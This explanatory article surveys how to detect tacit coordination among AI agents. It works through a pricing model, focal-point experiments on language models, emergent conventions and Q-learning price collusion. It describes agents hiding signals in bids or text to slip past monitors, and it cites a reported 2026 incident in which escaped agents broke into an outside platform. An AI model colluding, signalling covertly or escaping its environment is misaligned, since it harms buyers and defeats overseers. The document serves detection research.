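# Detecting tacit coordination among AI agents that do not communicate directly

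## What tacit coordination is and what a detector must rule out

Tacit coordination occurs when several agents' choices fit together even though the agents exchange no messages and have no explicit agreement. Among AI agents, meaning programs that choose actions on someone's behalf, it can arise between pricing algorithms that reset online prices every few minutes, or between language models that bid, buy and negotiate with little supervision. Economists have studied the same behaviour in human-run firms since the 1960s, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work. Such agents could keep prices high or get round their overseers' rules without leaving a conversation for an investigator to find.

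Direct communication means sending a message from one agent to another through a channel meant for that purpose, such as a chat or a shared message board. Tacit coordination is coordination without direct communication. It is often harmless, as when two delivery robots both keep to the right in a corridor. Tacit collusion is tacit coordination that benefits the agents and harms others, as when rival shops all keep their prices high. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) point out in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* that tacit collusion need not involve collusion in the legal sense, and suggest that "tacit coordination" might be a better term for lawyers.

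Sellers have to start an arrangement and then run it, and *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly* (Green, Marshall and Marx, 2013) reserves the word "tacit" for sellers who talk at neither stage. Economists would class a cartel as explicit if its members met once to settle what each would charge and how they would answer cheating, and afterwards only watched each other's prices. Yet from the second day, its price record may look exactly like that of sellers who never met. Retail petrol is a standard example of a market where coordination might need no talk, because every rival can see the prices on display. Even there, Canada's Competition Bureau found retailers telephoning one another to agree on pump prices.

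### Three routes

Agents can coordinate through shared salience without observing each other. For example, two sellers may both benefit from naming the same price. If a round number stands out to both, each may choose it because it expects the other to. An option like this is called a focal point, or Schelling point. Ivaldi and colleagues note that focal points may become less obvious as the number of firms grows, particularly when the firms differ.

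Agents can coordinate by responding to each other's actions only if they interact repeatedly and can see what the others did last time. For example, one seller may raise its price, wait to see whether its rivals follow, and lower it again if they don't. Or the rivals may respond to every price cut with their own until cutting is no longer profitable. The sellers share only the prices they would have had to post anyway.

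Hidden signals require an output that other agents can read and a shared way of reading it. In steganography, an agent hides a signal inside content that appears to serve another purpose, such as a bid, a sentence or a line of code. Another agent can pick up the signal, while an onlooker takes it for chance. Human bidders in American radio-spectrum auctions similarly signalled through the digits of their bids, and in 1997 the Federal Communications Commission responded by making bidders choose from a fixed list of amounts. Hidden signals are a borderline case of tacit coordination because they are messages sent outside the official channel. They belong with the other two routes because a monitor that searches the official channel for talk of coordination will find none.

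The routes can also run together. Sellers might open at a focal price and then hold it by answering cuts.

### A market with four sellers

A small market makes the incentives exact. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, used one to test language models as sellers, enlarging a two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues had introduced in 2020 for simpler learning algorithms. Four sellers offer similar but not identical products, each costing 1.00 to supply, and all four post prices at the same moment in every period. Buyers follow a logit rule, a standard formula in which a lower price wins a larger share of them but never all. Seller i's share is

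q_i = exp((2 − p_i)/0.25) ÷ [1 + Σ_j exp((2 − p_j)/0.25)]

where the sum runs over the four sellers. The 2 is the quality of each product. The 0.25 measures how different the products seem to buyers, and a smaller number would make buyers quicker to switch for a lower price. The 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying nothing. A seller's profit in one period is its margin times its share, (p_i − 1) × q_i.

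Under competition, each seller sets the price that maximizes its profit given what the others charge. Setting the derivative of profit to zero gives p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − q), where p is the seller's price and q is its share of buyers. All four sellers satisfy this equation when each charges 1.33 and serves 24.6 percent of buyers. This is the Nash price, at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone, and it serves as the competitive benchmark. It is above cost because the products differ, so some of each seller's customers would rather pay a little more than switch.

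A single owner of all four products would not lose a customer who switched from one of them to another. The owner's pricing rule therefore uses the combined share of all four products, p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − 4q), which gives the monopoly price of 2.05. This price maximises the sellers' joint profit. Any price above 1.33 is supracompetitive.

| | All four at the Nash price | All four at the monopoly price | One seller cuts, three stay |
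|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.61 for the cutter, 2.05 for the rest |
| Share of buyers per seller | 24.6% | 19.1% | 58.7% for the cutter, 9.7% for each other seller |
| Buyers who buy nothing | 1.7% | 23.7% | 12.1% |
| Profit per seller | 0.0815 | 0.2011 | 0.355 for the cutter, 0.103 for each other seller |

Researchers usually place an outcome between the two benchmarks with the collusion index Δ, the share of the gap between Nash profit and monopoly profit that the sellers capture:

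Δ = (average profit − 0.0815) ÷ (0.2011 − 0.0815)

A Δ of 0 is competition and 1 is full collusion, so sellers who average a profit of 0.141 each have a Δ of 0.5. Different prices can produce the same Δ, because profit rises with the common price only up to 2.05 and then falls as buyers leave. A common price of 1.59 and one of 2.46 both produce a Δ of 0.5. If all four sellers charged 3.00, each would earn 0.034 and Δ would be about −0.40, which looks like intense competition even though buyers would be paying far more than a cartel would charge. Lee therefore reports a price index alongside Δ. Both indices require knowing the sellers' costs and the buyers' demand, which is seldom possible outside a simulation.

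The right-hand column of the table shows why high prices are fragile. When its three rivals charge 2.05, a seller earns the most by lowering its price to about 1.61. This triples its share of buyers and raises its profit from 0.201 to 0.355, while each rival's profit falls by almost half. The rivals then have reason to cut their prices too. If every seller kept choosing the best reply to the previous period's prices, the common price would fall from 2.05 to 1.61, then 1.42, then 1.35, and so on towards 1.33.

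What could stop the slide is the prospect of tomorrow's profits. Suppose that every seller charges 2.05 for as long as all the others do, and goes back to 1.33 for good once anyone has cut. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of profit next period. A seller that keeps to the high price earns 0.2011 in every period, worth 0.2011/(1 − δ) in all. A seller that cuts earns 0.355 once and 0.0815 ever after, worth 0.355 + 0.0815 × δ/(1 − δ). Keeping to the high price pays at least as well when

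δ ≥ (0.355 − 0.201) ÷ (0.355 − 0.0815) ≈ 0.56

The numerator is the immediate gain from cutting the price. The denominator is how much profit falls between the period of the cut and the periods of punishment. The threat of punishment is credible because charging 1.33 is each seller's best reply once the others have returned to that price.

Sellers need less patience to sustain collusion when there are fewer of them. In the two-seller version of this market the threshold is about 0.39, because each seller has a larger share of the collusive profit to protect and fewer rivals to take customers from. Ivaldi and colleagues derive a threshold of 1 − 1/n for n sellers in the harsher case of identical products, where the smallest price cut captures every buyer and punishment drives profit to zero. That gives 0.50 for two sellers and 0.75 for four.

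A threshold of 0.56 is low. It corresponds to an interest rate of about 78 percent per period, far more than software that changes prices daily faces from one day to the next. Impatience will therefore rarely prevent automated sellers from colluding, provided that they can see each other's price cuts promptly. But the calculation shows only that collusion could last once it existed. Charging 1.33 forever is also stable, at any level of patience, and Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory offers little help in predicting which stable outcome an industry will reach. Evidence that a market is ripe for tacit collusion is therefore not enough to show that sellers are colluding.

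### The dispute over what counts as collusion

If the four sellers do hold 2.05, the price alone cannot settle whether they are colluding, according to Harrington (2019) in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*. Firms might have lobbied a government into imposing a price floor, and would then charge supracompetitive prices without colluding. Harrington defines collusion by a scheme of reward and punishment, in which each firm keeps its price high because it expects the others to price high if it does and to retaliate if it does not. The strategy of reverting to 1.33 is such a scheme. Economists also insist on this scheme because it distinguishes collusion from high prices that come from a "failure to optimize", where sellers have not noticed that a price cut would raise their profit (Calvano and colleagues, quoted in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*,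 2024).

Much of the computational literature takes an outcome-based view, in which supracompetitive prices between algorithms are "algorithmic collusion" regardless of what sustains them. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites Abada and colleagues' argument for this view, which is that the harm comes from the prices and not from the policies behind them, since buyers pay the same whichever policies produced them.

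Researchers studying AI agents outside markets needed a definition of collusion more general than one based on prices. In *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023) started from the everyday idea of collusion, which combines a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and mutual benefit at someone else's expense, and kept only the last part. They dropped secrecy and intention because victims suffer the same harm without them, and because it is doubtful whether software can be said to have intentions. Their definition compares two joint policies, each a full plan of action for every agent. One is weakly collusive relative to the other if at least two colluders each do better under it and at least one victim does worse. It is strongly collusive if both policies are also Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent could gain by changing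 only its own actions. In the four-seller market, sellers who hold the price at 2.05 under threat of reversion to competition collude strongly relative to permanent competition when δ is above 0.56, provided that the model counts buyers as players who can lose. Below 0.56, the plan is only weakly collusive, because each seller would gain by abandoning it.

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose detector HELIOS reads the internal activity of language models, object in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* that this reintroduces intention. Saying that an agent does better requires assigning it a utility, and language models may have no coherent one. Their example is the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI agents that had escaped their test environment. The coordination mattered because it damaged an outside party, though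 no agent lost by it and none obviously gained. The objection is strong in that case but much weaker in a market, where profit is a good measure of who gains. They also object to fixed labels of colluder and victim, since agents can change roles during a game.

Rose and colleagues define collusion in terms of communication rather than gains and losses. A group colludes if its members have all communicated, if the communication leads each to take an action that the system's operator regards as harmful, and if removing the communication would have prevented the action. Communication here includes contact through intermediaries and observing other agents' past actions, so a group that sends no messages can still collude. The definition therefore covers much of what other writers call tacit.

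Because that clause is so broad, the definition depends heavily on the causal one. In any market with public prices, every seller has watched every other, so the communication test excludes almost nobody after the opening period. Rose and colleagues drop the causal requirement in practice, because a monitor cannot always rerun events with a message removed, and accept observed communication together with harmful action. This is reasonable for building a detector, but it removes the part of the definition that would have excluded agents who acted alike for unconnected reasons.

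Other definitions differ on secrecy and intent. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) requires agents to coordinate secretly and against the system designer's rules, but allows the coordination to be tacit. It is unclear what secrecy means for shops that post every price in public. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses "colluding" for a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying intent.

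These definitions can classify the same behavior differently. In Lee's experiment, every seller that ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 opened at exactly 2.50, before it had seen any rival's price. Four such sellers would each earn 0.132 in that period, well above the Nash profit, and buyers would pay nearly twice the competitive price. Foxabbott and colleagues' test would classify this as weak collusion relative to Nash pricing. Harrington would want evidence of a punishment that sustains the high price, and a single opening price provides none. Under Rose and colleagues' definition, it cannot be collusion yet, because no seller has observed another.

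### Similar behaviour without coordination

The identical opening prices also raise the central difficulty for detection, because two different processes could have produced them. Each seller may have chosen 2.50 because it expected the others to, which would make the price a focal point. Or each may have chosen it without considering its rivals, because the same model tends to produce the same number when given the same instructions.

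Agents that share a model, or were trained on similar data, can match very often without coordinating. Suppose two agents independently pick option A in 90 percent of rounds and option B in the rest. They will make the same choice in 82 percent of rounds, since both pick A in 81 percent and both pick B in 1 percent. To find coordination here, an analyst has to compare the marginal distributions (how often each agent makes each choice) with the joint distribution (how often each combination occurs) and check whether the agents match more often than they would if they chose independently.

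Even an excess of matches can have an innocent cause, because agents often react to the same news. Suppose the cost of supply in the four-seller market rises from 1.00 to 1.20 for everyone. The Nash price then rises from 1.33 to 1.53, and four fully competing sellers raise their prices together by the same amount. An analyst who still believed the cost was 1.00 would compute a Δ of 0.38 and suspect them of coordinating. A change in demand can also raise prices. If buyers came to see the products as more distinct, so that the 0.25 in the formula became 0.35, the Nash price would rise from 1.33 to 1.46 even though the sellers were competing as before.

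A shared software vendor is a harder case. Two landlords or two retailers may buy the same pricing tool because it works better than what they could build, and their prices will then move alike because one program computes both. Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, grants that outsourcing pricing in this way has an efficiency rationale, and describes litigation in which plaintiffs allege that the vendor and its customers had an unlawful agreement. Similar prices would be expected under either explanation, so similarity alone cannot distinguish between them.

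High prices, like similar prices, can have innocent causes. Cho and Williams (2024), in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, modeled two sellers with pricing algorithms and closed off every channel for explicit or implicit collusion. The model still repeatedly produced collusive outcomes. Other researchers cited by Lee have traced apparently collusive prices to algorithms that stopped experimenting too early to discover that a lower price would be more profitable. Whether such outcomes are innocent depends on the definition, since the harm to buyers is real, but they are not evidence that the sellers are responding to each other.

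Showing that sellers respond to one another's prices is also not enough, because competitors do that too. In Lee's market, the best reply to rivals at 1.33 is 1.33, and the best reply to rivals at 2.05 is 1.61, so a purely self-interested seller raises its price when its rivals raise theirs. A seller is suspicious if it goes all the way to 2.05 and stays there, giving up the immediate profit from a price cut. Its restraint counts as collusion in Harrington's sense only if it could have found the more profitable price and held back because of how its rivals would respond. Prices alone seldom establish either condition, so some detectors test the algorithm itself, or read its reasoning or internal state.

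### Errors and scores

A detector uses its data to compute a score for each case and flags the cases that score above some threshold. A false positive, or type-I error, is an innocent case that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. A missed case, or type-II error, is a guilty one that it doesn't flag. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases missed cases.

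When coordination is rare, even a modest false-positive rate can produce more false findings than true ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 markets are collusive, and a detector catches 80 percent of the collusive markets but also flags 5 percent of the innocent ones. It flags 16 collusive markets and 49 innocent ones, so about three out of four accusations are wrong. That error rate may be tolerable in a screen, a statistical check on market data used only to choose where to investigate, but the detector's results would be useless as proof.

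Testing many possible groups of agents raises the chance of a false alarm. An investigator usually does not know which agents might be colluding, and Rose and colleagues count 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible groups of two or more among n agents, or 11 groups for four agents and 1,013 for ten. If an analyst ran 11 independent tests, one per group, each with a 5 percent false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 43 percent. Testing the same agents again every day also raises this chance unless the test accounts for the repetition.

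Researchers commonly compare detectors without fixing a threshold by reporting the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the detector scores a random guilty case above a random innocent one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if three guilty cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three innocent ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the guilty case scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. But a regulator that could accept no false positives would have to set the threshold above 0.7, and would catch only one of the three guilty cases.

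An AUROC also depends on which innocent cases the researchers chose. Colluding sellers are easy to distinguish from sellers whose costs never change and who run unrelated software. They are harder to distinguish from innocent competitors that face the same cost shocks and use the same model from the same vendor. A detector that scores 0.99 on the easy comparison may do little better than chance on the hard one.

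## Agents that pick the same option because it stands out

Schelling (1980) introduced focal points in *The Strategy of Conflict* with a couple who lose each other in a department store and have no plan for where to meet. The wife will go wherever she expects her husband to go, which depends on where he expects her to go. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too.

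Schelling tried puzzles of this kind on an informal sample of people. When they had to name the same side of a coin as a partner, 36 said heads and 6 said tails. When they all had to write the same positive number, two-fifths wrote 1. Most of those who had to meet a stranger somewhere in New York chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all of them chose noon.

An option must be both prominent and unique to serve as a focal point. When people chose a meeting place on a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads picked four different ones. Prominence also depends on who is choosing. Only people trained in mathematics would expect to meet at the centre of gravity of an irregular area.

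Focal points can help players coordinate even when they prefer different outcomes. In one of Schelling's games, two players won money if they named the same side of a coin. Heads paid $3 to player A and $2 to player B, and tails paid the reverse. Sixteen of 22 A's chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 B's. Because most A's chose heads, it was also the better choice for B, worth $1.45 on average against $0.82 for tails. Sellers who each prefer a different high price could settle on a prominent one for the same reason.

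### Measuring how often choices match

In a matching game, every pair of identical choices is a Nash equilibrium, so equilibrium theory alone can't predict which one the players will reach. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) adds a salience function, which scores how much each equilibrium stands out to a player. The focal point is the equilibrium with the highest score. Two players with different salience functions can still coordinate if the same equilibrium scores highest for both. If two equilibria tie for first place, the players need something they can both see to break the tie.

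Nobody can observe S directly, so researchers measure how concentrated people's choices are. Suppose n people choose among m options, and m_j of them choose option j. The coordination index is

CI = Σ_j m_j(m_j − 1) ÷ [n(n − 1)]

where the sum runs over the options. It is the chance that two people drawn at random from the sample made the same choice. For Schelling's coin puzzle it is (36 × 35 + 6 × 5) ÷ (42 × 41), or 0.75. The normalised coordination index, NCI = m × CI, allows comparisons between questions with different numbers of options. Random choice gives an NCI of about 1, and perfect agreement gives m. The coin puzzle scores 1.50 out of a possible 2.

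A focal point makes a much larger difference when there are more options. Two agents that each pick a whole number from 1 to 100 at random will match 1 percent of the time. If each picks 50 with probability 0.6, they will both pick 50 in 36 percent of rounds, and they may also match on other numbers.

These agents choose independently, so comparing their marginal and joint distributions would show no excess matches, even if each agent picked 50 only because it expected the other to. An analyst has to change the agents' situation instead and see whether their choices change.

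### How language models compare with people

Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, had already run such a comparison on people to test two theories of how focal points work. In cognitive hierarchy theory, players choose the option they guess others would lean towards without thinking. In team reasoning, players ask which rule would serve them all best if everyone followed it. One of the two experiments strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory.

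Aharon and colleagues gave language models the same questions, 14 from an experiment in Amsterdam and 14 from one in Nottingham. Each question had three versions. In the "pick" version, the model chose an option and earned the points shown on it. In the "guess" version, it earned the points only if it guessed what another language model would choose. In the "coordinate" version, both models earned the points if their choices matched. The researchers tested more than 20 models, asking each question 90 times and using three random orderings of the options. Their main analysis covers seven open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025. The table shows the average NCI for about 50 people in each city and for two families of models, pooling three Llama models from Meta and two Qwen models from Alibaba.

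| | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam: people | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Amsterdam: Llama | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Amsterdam: Qwen | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham: people | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Nottingham: Llama | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Nottingham: Qwen | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

People match only slightly more often than chance under "pick", and much more often under "coordinate", when they have a reason to match. The models match almost as often under "pick" as under "coordinate". If an NCI of 1 is chance, the Llama and Qwen models' gain over chance under "pick" was more than 80 percent of their gain under "coordinate", compared with about 15 percent for people. A high match rate between models is therefore good evidence that they are similar, but poor evidence that they are trying to match.

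Models from one family match more often than a mixed group, because their answers vary less. When Aharon and colleagues pooled all seven models, including two from OpenAI, people did clearly better than the models on the Nottingham questions under "guess" and "coordinate". Some of the widest gaps came from options that stand out for cultural reasons. Asked to choose among five times of the week, most people trying to match chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. Given four American states and the Canadian province of Ontario, people converged on Florida, and the models mostly took whichever option came first in the list. Among prizes, people chose money and the models often chose chocolate. The models' NCI on the prize question was 2.80 under "pick" and 2.71 under "coordinate", so asking them to match did not help.

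Aharon and colleagues also ran OpenAI's GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and found that more reasoning did not clearly improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. The larger model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote a long rationale and then chose the first option anyway, which does not help it match a partner that sees the list in a different order.

Shared instructions had a much larger effect. Telling the models to answer as a person from Nottingham or Amsterdam brought the mixed group up to or above human performance. But it also raised matching under "pick", where the Qwen models' NCI on the Amsterdam questions rose from 1.77 to 2.98. Two shops that give their pricing agents similar background instructions could likewise unintentionally make the agents more alike.

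An investigator may also fail to recognise a model's focal point. When offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people tended to choose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. When Aharon and colleagues mixed GPT-oss-120B's answers with people's answers in the "coordinate" condition, the NCI fell by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham.

The same researchers tested a game in which the players' interests partly conflict. Two players see discs of different values on a nine-by-nine board, and each decides separately which player should get each disc. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player receives its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. With five discs there are 32 ways to agree, all of them Nash equilibria. GPT-oss-120B, paired with students' recorded choices, behaved much like a simple program that gives each disc to the nearer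 player. The model and its human partner together earned 60.6 points, compared with 47.3 for the smaller GPT-oss-20B and its partner, and 51.5 for two students. More reasoning again did not improve results. Two sellers could use the same rule to divide up customers without communicating.

### Separating similarity from an aim to match

The most direct test is to compare choices under different instructions, as Bardsley and colleagues did. Suppose a model picks 50 in 20 percent of runs when it has no reason to match, and in 60 percent when matching is rewarded. The chance that two independent runs both pick 50 rises from 4 to 36 percent, and the aim to match accounts for the rise. If the model picks 50 in 60 percent of runs under both instructions, the similarity between the agents is enough to explain the matches. The model may still have considered its partner, since a model that already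 favours the obvious option has no need to change its choice.

This comparison is harder to make in a market. The Claude sellers in Lee's experiment all opened at 2.50, and an investigator might want to know whether they would choose that price without rivals. But removing the rivals also changes the most profitable price, so a different opening price wouldn't show that the sellers had been trying to match each other.

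Shuffling the options detects matches that come from position. Two agents that always take the first of five options will match every time if they see the same list, but only 20 percent of the time if each sees its own random ordering. Changing the labels tests whether the agents are responding to a name or number rather than the option itself. However, the label may be the focal point, as it is when people trying to match each other both choose heads over tails. So if matching drops sharply after relabelling, the investigator knows what the agents were matching on, but not whether they were trying to match.

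Replacing one agent with a different model shows how much of the matching depends on a shared model. If the remaining agent doesn't know about the swap and sees none of its partner's choices, its behaviour can't change, so a fall in the match rate measures only how differently the two models choose. Telling the agent that its partner is no longer a copy is more informative. If it then changes its choice, it must be using some expectation about that partner, provided the investigator can rule out a simple reaction to the new wording.

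When agents interact repeatedly, the investigator can also compare them with agents from independent runs. Suppose two agents in the same market choose the same option in 60 percent of rounds, while agents from separate but identical markets do so in 36 percent. Their shared model and instructions can explain the 36 percent, but something that happened within the market has to explain the rest. If all the agents make a single choice without observing one another, the two rates should be equal, so the comparison can't detect a focal point.

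### Conventions that agents learn from each other

Agents can also create a focal point by playing together. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters from a list that was reshuffled for each agent every time. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its own choices, its partners' choices, the outcomes and its score for its last five interactions. It saw no other messages, didn't know who its partners were and wasn't told that it belonged to a population.

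Every population settled on a single letter. Populations of three of the four models tested, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so within about 15 rounds, and populations of 200 agents also agreed. Agents were rewarded only for matching their current partner, so none was aiming for a group-wide convention.

Some letters won more often than others, and individual preferences explain only part of this. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly preferred A from the start, and A always won. But when only Q and M were available, copies of Llama 3.1 with no memory chose M in 50.8 percent of 10,000 trials, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. After a match, agents almost always kept their letter, and after a failure they almost always switched. By the third interaction, the share choosing M had risen to 56.3 percent, because agents returned to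 M more readily than to Q. After failing with M and then Q, they returned to M 84.8 percent of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, they returned to Q only 45.1 percent of the time. Further interactions amplified this difference until the whole population agreed.

A detector that tests each agent alone would miss this bias, because it appears only after the agents have a history. Comparing populations from independent runs works better. If half the populations settled on Q and half on M, agents would always match others in their own population but match outsiders only half the time. The contrast is weaker when most populations favour the same letter, and disappears if they all do. In that case, an investigator could still compare the settled choices with choices made without memory, and see the shift from 50.8 percent towards complete agreement.

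A few agents can also change a convention. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the rival letter and measured how many it took to convert the rest. The share of agents needed ranged from 2 percent for one combination of model and letter to 67 percent for another. Two populations that currently behave the same way can therefore differ greatly in how easily an outsider could steer them.

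### Coordination that requires different choices

Similarity hurts agents that need to make different choices, so games that reward different choices are another way to distinguish similarity from coordination. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies of the same model that knew they were playing a copy but could not communicate. The copies scored above the Nash baseline in most two-player games, but the open-weight models fell below it in games that reward different choices and in games like Schelling's unequal coin puzzle, where the players want to match but prefer different options. Teams were much less reliable than pairs.

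Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied groups of ten agents that had to take different roles. Each agent guessed a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents didn't know the size of the group or see each other's guesses, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 215 and all ten agents search by halving the remaining range, they each guess 25, 12, 18, 21, 23 and then 22. Ten guesses of 21 total 210 and ten guesses of 22 total 220, so no whole number is left to try. They could succeed if five guessed 21 and five guessed 22, but identical agents have no way to decide which of them should guess each number.

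Riedl compared a plain prompt, a prompt that gave each agent a personality, and one that also told agents to consider what others might guess and to complement them. The analysis used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It looked in particular for synergy, meaning information that several agents' guesses provide only in combination. For example, if the next total is too high exactly when one of two agents guessed high and the other low, neither guess predicts anything alone, but the two together predict the result perfectly. One of the measures was

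S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σ_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})

Here I is mutual information, V_t is the group's error in round t, and X_{k,t} is agent k's guess minus an equal share of the target. A positive S means that the group's error predicts the next error better than the summed contributions of the separate guesses do. S can be negative even when synergy exists, because the formula subtracts information more than once if several agents share it.

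Any measure of synergy needs a baseline, because short records produce spurious synergy. Riedl shuffled the guesses between agents within each round to remove stable roles, and shuffled the records over time to break up the agents' joint dynamics. Shuffling can't fully account for all ten agents reacting to the same "too high" or "too low" feedback, so Riedl also simulated agents that use this feedback to halve the range, without coordinating.

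The choice of baseline changed the result. A measure of synergy between pairs of agents was significant in 37 percent of the plain groups and 44 percent of the personality groups, but in only 18 percent of the groups told to think about others. Used as a detector, it would have more often flagged the groups with the least reason to coordinate. In a stricter analysis that sorted guesses into three levels and used the simulated agents as the baseline, only the groups told to think about others still showed synergy. They were also the only groups in which three agents' guesses together reliably predicted the group's next error.

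These differences would have been hard to see from results alone, because success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Groups did better when they showed both synergy and redundancy, meaning information that several agents share, and *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) interprets this as a balance between integration and differentiation. The measures are better suited to comparing sets of experiments than to accusing a particular group of coordinating, because only 3.5 percent of the 600 groups had a value of S significant at the 5 percent level, fewer than expected by chance, although the pooled evidence was very strong. Riedl tested only one task, in which the experimenter knew the target and could calculate each agent's equal share of it.

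## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

In simulations, fairly simple software has learned by trial and error to keep prices high. Sellers that can respond to each other's past prices don't need an option that stands out in order to coordinate. Most of the evidence comes from Q-learning, which Watkins proposed in 1989 as a way for a single agent to learn good decisions in an environment whose rules stay the same.

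### How Q-learning works

A Q-learning seller keeps a table with a row for every situation it can face and a column for every price it can charge. The situation is the state, s, and the price is the action, a. The entry Q(s, a) is the seller's current estimate of the total discounted profit from charging a in state s and pricing as well as it can from then on. In every period the seller goes through four steps:

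1. It reads the state, for example the prices that both sellers charged in the previous period.
2. It charges the price with the highest entry in that row. With probability ε it explores instead, by picking a price at random.
3. It observes its profit π, which is the reward, and the new state s′.
4. It updates the entry it has just used.

The update formula is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

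where the maximum runs over the prices a′ that the seller could charge next. The learning rate α is the weight on new information, and δ is the discount factor. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the entry stands at 5.00. The seller earns 0.30, and the best entry in the new state is 5.20. The new information values the choice at 0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20 = 5.24, so the entry rises to 5.04. Every other entry stays as it was, which makes Q-learning slow.

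A lone seller that explores enough will eventually learn the right values, but two sellers aren't guaranteed to, because each one's rival keeps changing its behaviour as it learns.

### The two-seller experiment

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two Q-learning sellers in the two-seller version of the logit market described earlier, where the Nash price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Each seller chose among 15 prices, from just below the Nash price to just above the monopoly price, and based its choice only on the two prices from the previous period. Each seller therefore had 225 possible states and a Q-table with 3,375 entries.

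The sellers began by pricing at random and did so less often over time, with probability ε = e^(−βt) in period t. In the setting the researchers examined most closely, β was 4 × 10⁻⁶, so a seller priced at random 67 percent of the time after 100,000 periods and 2 percent of the time after a million. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and treated a session as finished once neither seller's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods.

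The collusion index Δ averaged 0.85 in that setting and stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 across 10,000 combinations of α and β. Yet both sellers settled on the same constant price in only 28 percent of sessions. In the rest, they settled on different constant prices or their prices moved in a repeating cycle, so a check for identical prices would miss most of the collusion.

| Change to the two-seller market | Average Δ |
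|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| 100 possible prices | 0.70 |
| One seller's cost falls from 1.00 to 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Large random shifts in demand | 0.70 |
| A competitor enters and leaves at random | Below 0.60 |
| Discount factor of 0.35 | 0.16 |

The last row is a check on the others. Its discount factor of 0.35 is below the threshold of about 0.39 that two sellers need to sustain collusion, and Δ falls almost to 0.12, the value that would result if the sellers rounded the Nash price up to the next available price. Sellers without memory, which cannot punish anyone, also made only modest gains. In an older simulation by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), short-sighted sellers without memory restricted output even more than sellers that could punish, which suggested that they had failed to learn.

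Learning took 850,000 periods on average in the middle of the range of settings, or about eight years if sellers reset their prices every five minutes. Firms could train their algorithms in a simulation first, but Calvano and colleagues found that most of what a seller learned applied only to the partner it had trained with. When they paired sellers from different sessions, Δ dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original time. Eschenbaum and colleagues (2022), as summarised in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), likewise found that collusion broke down when algorithms moved from their training environment to the market.

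### Forcing a seller to cut its price

High prices might mean only that neither seller had discovered how profitable a price cut would be. To test this, Calvano and colleagues waited until each pair had settled, then made one seller charge, for a single period, the price that would earn it the most in that period. They then let that seller return to its learned strategy and tracked both sellers' prices.

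Suppose both sellers charge 1.78, one of the most common outcomes. The most profitable immediate cut for either seller is to 1.61, which raises its profit from 0.323 to 0.355. In the next period, its rival drops to about 1.54, and the seller that cut first charges slightly more. If both charged 1.54, each would earn 0.250, so one period at that price would cost the first seller more than twice what it gained. Prices usually climb back within five to seven periods. Across all sessions, the rival's response made the cut unprofitable more than 95 percent of the time.

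Economists read this pattern as collusion because it is the kind of reward and punishment scheme that Harrington's definition requires. The return to high prices shows that the low prices were a temporary penalty. A permanent price war would also deter price cuts, but sellers that experiment with prices would start one by accident and get stuck in it. Calvano and colleagues never observed permanent punishment.

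The rival's price cut alone does not show coordination, because 1.53 is the reply to 1.61 that maximizes immediate profit. But an ordinary competitor would not have charged 1.78 beforehand or raised its price again afterwards. The responses to small cuts are stronger evidence. When one seller cut its price only slightly, both sellers went well below that reduced price in the next period, which is hard to explain as a system drifting back to its resting point. Harsher responses were also associated with higher profits across the settings, with a correlation of 0.76.

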